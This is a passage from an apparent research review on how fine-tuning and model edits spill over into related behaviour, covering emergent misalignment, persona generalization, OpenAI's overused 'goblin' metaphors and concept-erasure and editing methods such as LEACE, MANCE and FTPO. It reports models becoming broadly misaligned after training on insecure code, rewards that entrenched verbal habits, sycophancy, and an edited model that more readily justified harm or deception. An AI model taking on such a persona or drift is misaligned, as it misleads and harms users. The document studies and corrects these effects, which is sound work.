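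The narrow solution is fragile. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) notes that the misalignment spreads again after a little training without the penalty. In its own tests, the penalty also made it much harder for models to learn harmless tasks that differed from their earlier behavior, because such tasks require the drift that the penalty discourages.

Limiting the parameters helps less. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe medical or sports advice and measured unsafe answers both on the trained subject and on others. If *p*_in and *p*_out are the two rates, the results fell close to a line:

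Φ⁻¹(*p*_out) ≈ *a* + *b*Φ⁻¹(*p*_in)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope *b* measures how strongly unsafe behavior carries over. With a slope of 0.5, an increase from 50% to 84% on the trained subject could accompany an increase from 16% to 31% on another.

Changing the rank of LoRA or the strength of weight decay, which keeps parameters small, moved models along the line but barely changed its slope. These changes reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less, much as the theory of tangent-space overlap would suggest. Training only the last three layers changed the slope. For models trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.37 when only the last three layers were trained and 0.63 when only the first three were. Models with only the last three layers trained could therefore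 learn the unsafe medical advice well and apply it less often elsewhere. Excessive flattery, however, spread almost completely to other subjects whichever layers the researchers trained.

The difference between layers fits Minegishi and colleagues' finding that features of bad data were closest to toxic features in the early layers. But a change in an early layer also passes through more of the network, which could widen its effects even if feature closeness plays no part. Steering did not show the same steady decline with depth, and Mukherjee and colleagues leave the cause open.

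### Experiments that would separate the accounts

These explanations can all be partly true. Training on text by malicious characters may have brought the directions for insecure code and toxicity close together, and that closeness may be why the general solution is easier to learn. Most existing results fit more than one explanation, so distinguishing them requires tests where their predictions differ.

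The most direct test would change the angle between the features for insecure code and toxic text, then fine-tune on the same insecure code. Wybitul and colleagues came close to this for unlearning when they trained models with biology set apart from other knowledge, and a similar experiment could set toxic text apart. If superposition causes the spread, misalignment should fall roughly in line with the cosine similarity between the two features, while moving toxic features away from an unrelated subject should not reduce it. If the model instead uses a malicious character because it helps to predict insecure code, some misalignment should remain even when the directions are perpendicular.

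Another test would measure many traits after a single fine-tuning run. Under the superposition account, each trait should rise in proportion to its closeness to the trained feature, even if it doesn't fit a malicious character. Under the persona account, traits of the same character should rise together, including those far from the trained feature. Weird generalization is well suited to this test because researchers can list old-fashioned spellings, beliefs and inventions in advance and measure their distances from the bird names.

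Researchers could also use models saved at different points in their original training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) fine-tuned such models on the same insecure code. Some became more misaligned and others became slightly safer, and the effect reversed direction repeatedly across the saved models. Measuring the angles and persona features before each fine-tuning run would show which predicts the reversals. If the angles barely change between two saved models that respond in opposite ways, closeness cannot be the whole explanation.

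The experiments on a pre-existing persona subspace are evidence against the simplest superposition account. If the harm came only from the part of each update that points along toxic directions, removing the persona directions from the weight gradients should have prevented the spread, but only removing them from the hidden states prevented it. The model seems to need the persona directions while it computes its answers during training, which better supports the idea that they help it fit the bad examples. Repeating the experiment with equally close directions unrelated to any character would show whether closeness alone can have the same effect.

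## Correcting one habit without changing its relatives

In November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in conversation. When OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits, it found that use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52% (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026). Later models used such creatures in metaphors even more often.

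### Where the goblins came from

ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the one called Nerdy told the model to be playful. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

OpenAI traced much of the habit to reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same tasks. This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI also found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It describes a feedback loop in which rewarded answers became training examples, which made the words even more likely.

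The search turned up other overused creatures as well: raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog", however, were legitimate.

OpenAI did not measure any embeddings, so we don't know whether vectors explain this family of words. It describes the reward as favoring metaphors with creatures in general, so training may have made "raccoon" more likely directly, with no spread from "goblin". The 76.2% figure covers only goblins and gremlins, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would train a model with a reward that favors "goblin" alone and see whether raccoons still appear. A geometric explanation would also have to explain why the model overused pigeons but not frogs.

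OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered out training data that contained creature words. Creature mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after the personality was retired, but OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained after the other two fixes. GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to reduce these mentions.

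A developer can correct a model's habit by giving it an instruction, blocking words as it writes, erasing a concept from its hidden states, or changing its weights. *Don't Say It!* (2026) applies the first three methods to Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using certain related words.

### Telling the model not to

The Codex instruction, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes, forbids "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. It names the known relatives and covers unknown ones with a general category. It also allows animals such as frogs when they are relevant, an exception that a list of blocked words cannot express.

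Telling a model not to use a word can make the word more likely. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined cases in which models used a word despite such an instruction. In about 27% of these failures, the instruction had raised the word's probability. In another 40%, it had lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but the late feed-forward layers still made the word the most likely output. In the rest, the instruction had made little difference. The paper suggests forbidding a category, such as cities, without naming the word itself. This avoids the problem but also forbids other words in the category, so the instruction needs a good exception for those that should stay allowed.

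Instructions may also weaken as a conversation continues. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that the forbidden concept rebounds immediately after the instruction, and rebounds more strongly when the text that follows the instruction is long or related in meaning. This could matter for coding agents, which often work through long texts.

The concept also stays in the hidden states. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measured how easily a concept could be recovered from them. Recovery was easiest when the prompt simply mentioned the concept, somewhat harder when the prompt told the model to suppress it, and much harder when the concept was absent. An instruction against goblins could therefore leave the scores of related words higher than if the prompt had not mentioned goblins, though the study did not measure those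 scores.

### Blocking words as the model writes

The simplest way to block a word is to give its token a logit so low that the model never chooses it. But many words consist of several tokens. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) give the example of "catatonic", which might split into "cat" and "atonic". Blocking "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with that token, so the edit spreads through shared spelling rather than shared meaning. When they blocked 8,000 patterns this way in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, its writing quality fell to 28 out of 100.

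Their alternative waits until the whole word or phrase has appeared. The program then goes back to the first token of the phrase, reduces its probability and draws again. With a strength *s* between 0 and 1, the new probability before rescaling is

*p*_new = *p*_old × 10^(−10*s*)

At *s* = 0.2, the probability shrinks 100-fold. This nearly eliminates a word that was only a little more likely than the alternatives, but the model can still use a word that the context makes very likely. For example, the method can discourage "tapestry" in most texts and still allow it in an essay about tapestries.

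In their tests, the method removed all the listed patterns and slightly improved the writing, but frequent backtracking cut generation speed by 69% to 96%. Like any block, it also shifts the blocked word's probability to alternatives, so the developer has to list every related word that should go. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that ban lists can change a model's words without changing its judgments.

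### Erasing a concept with LEACE

Suppose a developer wants to remove creature metaphors from the hidden states themselves. Linear concept erasure changes the hidden states so that no linear classifier can tell texts with the concept from texts without it. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this happens exactly when the two groups have the same average hidden state. Many edits would achieve this, and the LEACE method makes the one that moves the hidden states least, as measured by the average squared distance:

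1. Subtract the overall average and rescale the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction (whitening).
2. Find each rescaled state's component along the direction that separates the two groups' averages.
3. Undo the rescaling for that component, then subtract it from the original hidden state.

Let δ be the difference between the two groups' averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance of the hidden states. For a concept that is either present or absent, the three steps amount to

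new *h* = *h* − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(*h* − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction has the same form as a neighbor's share of a ROME edit. The method subtracts a multiple of δ, which contains everything that differs on average between the groups. If texts with creatures are usually playful, part of δ is playfulness.

For example, let the first coordinate of a hidden state measure playfulness and the second measure creature metaphors. Of ten texts, four are playful and use creature metaphors, one is playful without them, one is serious with them, and four are serious without them. The five texts with creature metaphors average (0.8, 1) and the other five average (0.2, 0), so the difference δ is (0.6, 1).

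| Text | Before | After LEACE | After the task-conditional version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playful, with creatures | (1, 1) | (0.7, 0.5) | (1, 0.8) |
| Playful, without | (1, 0) | (1.3, 0.5) | (1, 0.8) |
| Serious, with creatures | (0, 1) | (−0.3, 0.5) | (0, 0.2) |
| Serious, without | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.5) | (0, 0.2) |

After LEACE, both groups average (0.5, 0.5), as intended. But the method also makes playful creature texts look less playful and serious texts without creatures look more playful. Nor does it fully remove the target. Among the playful texts, a classifier can still pick out the ones with creatures, because their first coordinate is 0.7 and the others' is 1.3.

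*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable when two yes-or-no attributes are correlated. An edit that keeps a linear signal for playfulness cannot hide creatures from linear classifiers both across all texts and within each level of playfulness. The paper's task-conditional version of LEACE gives up the first goal and removes only the creature-related differences among equally playful texts. In the last column of the table, playfulness is intact, and the second coordinate reflects only how common creatures are at each level of playfulness.

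He and colleagues tested LEACE and a task-conditional version of it on images. In one set of chest X-rays, 88% of images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Erasing information about the tube with LEACE made the collapsed lung harder for linear classifiers to detect. The task-conditional version recovered most of that loss, but it needs labels for both attributes, so a developer has to know which related attribute to protect.

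### Staying near natural hidden states with MANCE

LEACE also leaves behind anything that only a nonlinear classifier can detect. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, propose a method that targets this remainder and doesn't need a list of neighbors. They assume that the hidden states of natural text fill only a small, curved region of the space, called a manifold, and that an edit does less damage if it stays within that region. For each hidden state, the method works as follows:

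1. Find the most similar hidden states from natural text and calculate the main directions in which they vary. These approximate the manifold near that point.
2. Train a small neural network to detect the concept, and calculate the gradient of its prediction with respect to the hidden state.
3. Keep only the part of the gradient that lies along the directions from step 1, with more weight on directions in which the natural states vary more.
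4. Reduce the hidden state's component along the resulting direction. Limit the move to a fixed fraction of the average distance to the natural neighbors.
5. Repeat, retraining the detector every eight rounds to find what remains of the concept.

If *û* is the direction from step 3, scaled to length 1, step 4 changes the hidden state to

new *h* = *h* − λ(*h* · *û*)*û*

where λ is as large as the limit allows, up to a fixed maximum.

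Avitan and colleagues tested 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters on three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each, they chose one other concept to preserve, such as profession when erasing gender. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate a newly trained nonlinear classifier could still be than guessing the most common answer. Each column limits how much the edit may reduce accuracy on the preserved concept, and the number in parentheses is how many of the 39 tests stayed within that limit. MANCE++ first applies LEACE and a similar step for differences in covariance.

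| Method | At most 1 point lost | At most 3 points lost |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| MANCE | 5.3 (35) | 2.0 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) |
| MANCE++ without the manifold constraint | 5.7 (20) | 9.8 (30) |

The last row suggests that the constraint matters, but this version also replaced the separate step limits with one step size for all hidden states. Some of the difference may therefore come from the step limits rather than the manifold's shape.

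Removing a concept still damaged closely related ones. Gender correlates strongly with profession in the test data, and MANCE++ reduced gender detection to chance in only 3 of 13 models when profession accuracy could drop by at most one point. With a limit of five points, it succeeded in 12. The method could also damage concepts that nobody measured. Because all these scores come from classifiers trained on the edited vectors, they do not show whether a model would stop writing about the concept.

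### Changing the weights

Changing the weights makes the correction permanent without slowing the model down, but the effects can spread through every shared parameter. Orthogonalizing a word's unembedding vector, filtering preference pairs and penalizing drift with KL divergence can limit that spread. Null-space editing serves the same purpose for factual edits, and local teachers and separated training serve it for unlearning.

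Paech and colleagues developed final token preference optimization (FTPO) to make a model use overused words less often. It trains the model on text that stops just before an unwanted word. If the next word in a story would be the princess's name, "Elara" is the rejected token and several other plausible names, such as "Nadia" and "Freya", are the preferred ones. Using several alternatives makes it less likely that one of them becomes the next overused name.

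The loss has three parts. One raises the preferred tokens' logits above the rejected token's logit and switches off once the gap is large enough. Another lets these logits move freely within a set range and penalizes them beyond it. The last holds all the other logits near their original values *y*ⱼ^ref by penalizing

(1/*n*) Σⱼ (*y*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ^ref)²

where *n* is the number of other tokens. This directly discourages the spread from one token's score to its neighbors' scores. The method also trains the output layer, so it can lower one token's logit without moving the shared hidden state.

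In the same Gemma model, FTPO removed 83% to 92% of the unwanted patterns and kept writing quality within 1% of the original. DPO removed 80% to 82%, and quality fell by 6 to 15 points. But FTPO's penalty protects close neighbors only weakly, because it averages over the whole vocabulary. If ten synonyms among 100,000 other tokens each move by 2, the average squared change is only 0.0004. The suppression score counts only listed patterns, so it would not show whether such synonyms had become more common.

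### Building a neighbor test

A test of whether a correction has changed a habit's relatives should cover synonyms, antonyms, related entities and negated prompts, plus distant controls unrelated to the target. Before making the correction, the developer decides whether the output for each item should change. Otherwise, the developer can too easily call a surprising change propagation if it looks good and spillover if it looks bad.

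Wu and colleagues recommend measuring both the share of answers that contain a pattern and the share in which someone judges at least one use of it unnecessary. For "frog" in ChatGPT, the second share would be much lower than the first, so counting words is not enough.

The table shows a small test set for "goblin", with invented results per 1,000 answers. The first four rows use ordinary requests for help, such as "Why does my program crash?", and count only unnecessary metaphors.

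| What to count | Role in the test | Expected change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Goblin" | Target | Fall | 40 | 4 |
| "Gremlin" | Synonym | Fall | 20 | 46 |
| "Raccoon" or "troll" | Related entities | Fall | 15 | 14 |
| "Angel" | Opposite | None | 5 | 6 |
| "Goblin" after "Which creatures steal children in folk tales?" | Legitimate use | None | 600 | 410 |
| "Frog" after "Which animals start life as tadpoles?" | Related entity | None | 985 | 983 |
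| "Goblin" after "Explain the crash without mentioning goblins" | Negated prompt | No rise | 8 | 3 |
| Correct answers to "What is 17 × 6?" | Distant control | None | 998 | 998 |

The correction cut unwanted goblins by 90%, but the total for all unwanted creatures fell only about 15%, from 75 to 64, because gremlins replaced most of the goblins. A developer who checked only the target would miss this replacement. The correction also removed almost a third of the goblins from answers about folk tales, where they belonged. The distant control shows none of these changes.

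The labels follow OpenAI's aim of fewer creature metaphors in general, so the model should also use "gremlin" less often. "Goblin" has no true antonym, so "angel" is only a rough opposite. For an overused adjective such as "intricate", the obvious opposite would be "simple". The model should still use "simple" as often as before, even though its vector is probably similar to that of "intricate".

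The test should include some neighbors chosen by people and others chosen using the model's own unembedding vectors and hidden states, because the lists will differ. The controls should include random words about as common as the neighbors, so that a general change in style isn't mistaken for spread. The test also needs different kinds of prompts, since a synonym can become more likely in one context and less likely in another. If the correction used a list of neighbors to protect, the test should include neighbors that were not on that list.

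The 5,000 examples that Mann and colleagues published are a useful pattern to follow for negated prompts because they vary the text between the instruction and the answer.

Detecting a change in how often a model uses a rare word takes many answers. With 1,000 answers from before the edit and 1,000 from after, a rise from 5 uses to 10 is about 1.3 times its standard error and could easily be chance. Recording the probability the model gives the word at fixed points in a text can reveal smaller changes, but it misses uses that the developer did not anticipate.

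### Searching for side effects nobody listed

A fixed test covers only the relatives that someone thought of. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, developed a search that needs no list:

1. Group many prompts by topic, and have the original and the changed model answer the same ones.
2. Show a language model about 20 answers from each model for one topic, and ask it to describe how they differ.
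3. Give the description to a second language model, along with new answers. Without knowing which model wrote each answer, it rates how well the answer fits either model's description.
4. Keep the description only if the ratings separate the two models better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

As a check, Pope and colleagues told a model to adopt each of 36 personas, such as a Buddhist or a music lover. The search found the persona in every run, even when the prompts were about other subjects.

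They then used ROME to change ten facts in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. In one edit, Abel Seyler, an 18th-century theater director, was living in Tirana, Albania, when he died. On a standard test of 135 attitudes and traits, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", the edited model's answers changed by an average of only about 0.015. But when the original and edited models wrote longer answers to the same statements, the search found an average of 41 confirmed differences.

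The edited model often went off topic and wrote about politics or human rights in Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. When asked to complete sentences about entertainers, it routinely turned the entertainers into political figures with Soviet or Albanian connections. It also started describing people with diagnostic labels and questionnaire scales, and it justified harm or deception more readily.

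Pope and colleagues plausibly suggest that the Tirana edit explains the drift to Albania, but they did not repeat the experiment without that edit. Another of the ten edits had Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic, as its new answer, and might explain some of the Soviet material. Pope and colleagues did not measure whether any of these places had similar vectors.

Most of the differences were subtle. On the attitude prompts, the second language model's ratings correctly ranked a pair of answers, one from each model, about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The number of confirmed differences depended on which model did the rating. Averaged over three sets of prompts, the main rating model confirmed 29 differences, and two others confirmed 14 and 17.

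Which differences the search confirms also depends on the prompts. For a Llama 2 model trained to forget Harry Potter, it confirmed none on the attitude prompts but about 10 out of 50 on unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, where the model more often left blanks or gave wrong details. Any confirmed difference can be added to the fixed test as a new item. For the edited Llama 3, one such item would count how often Albania appears in biographies of entertainers who have never been there.
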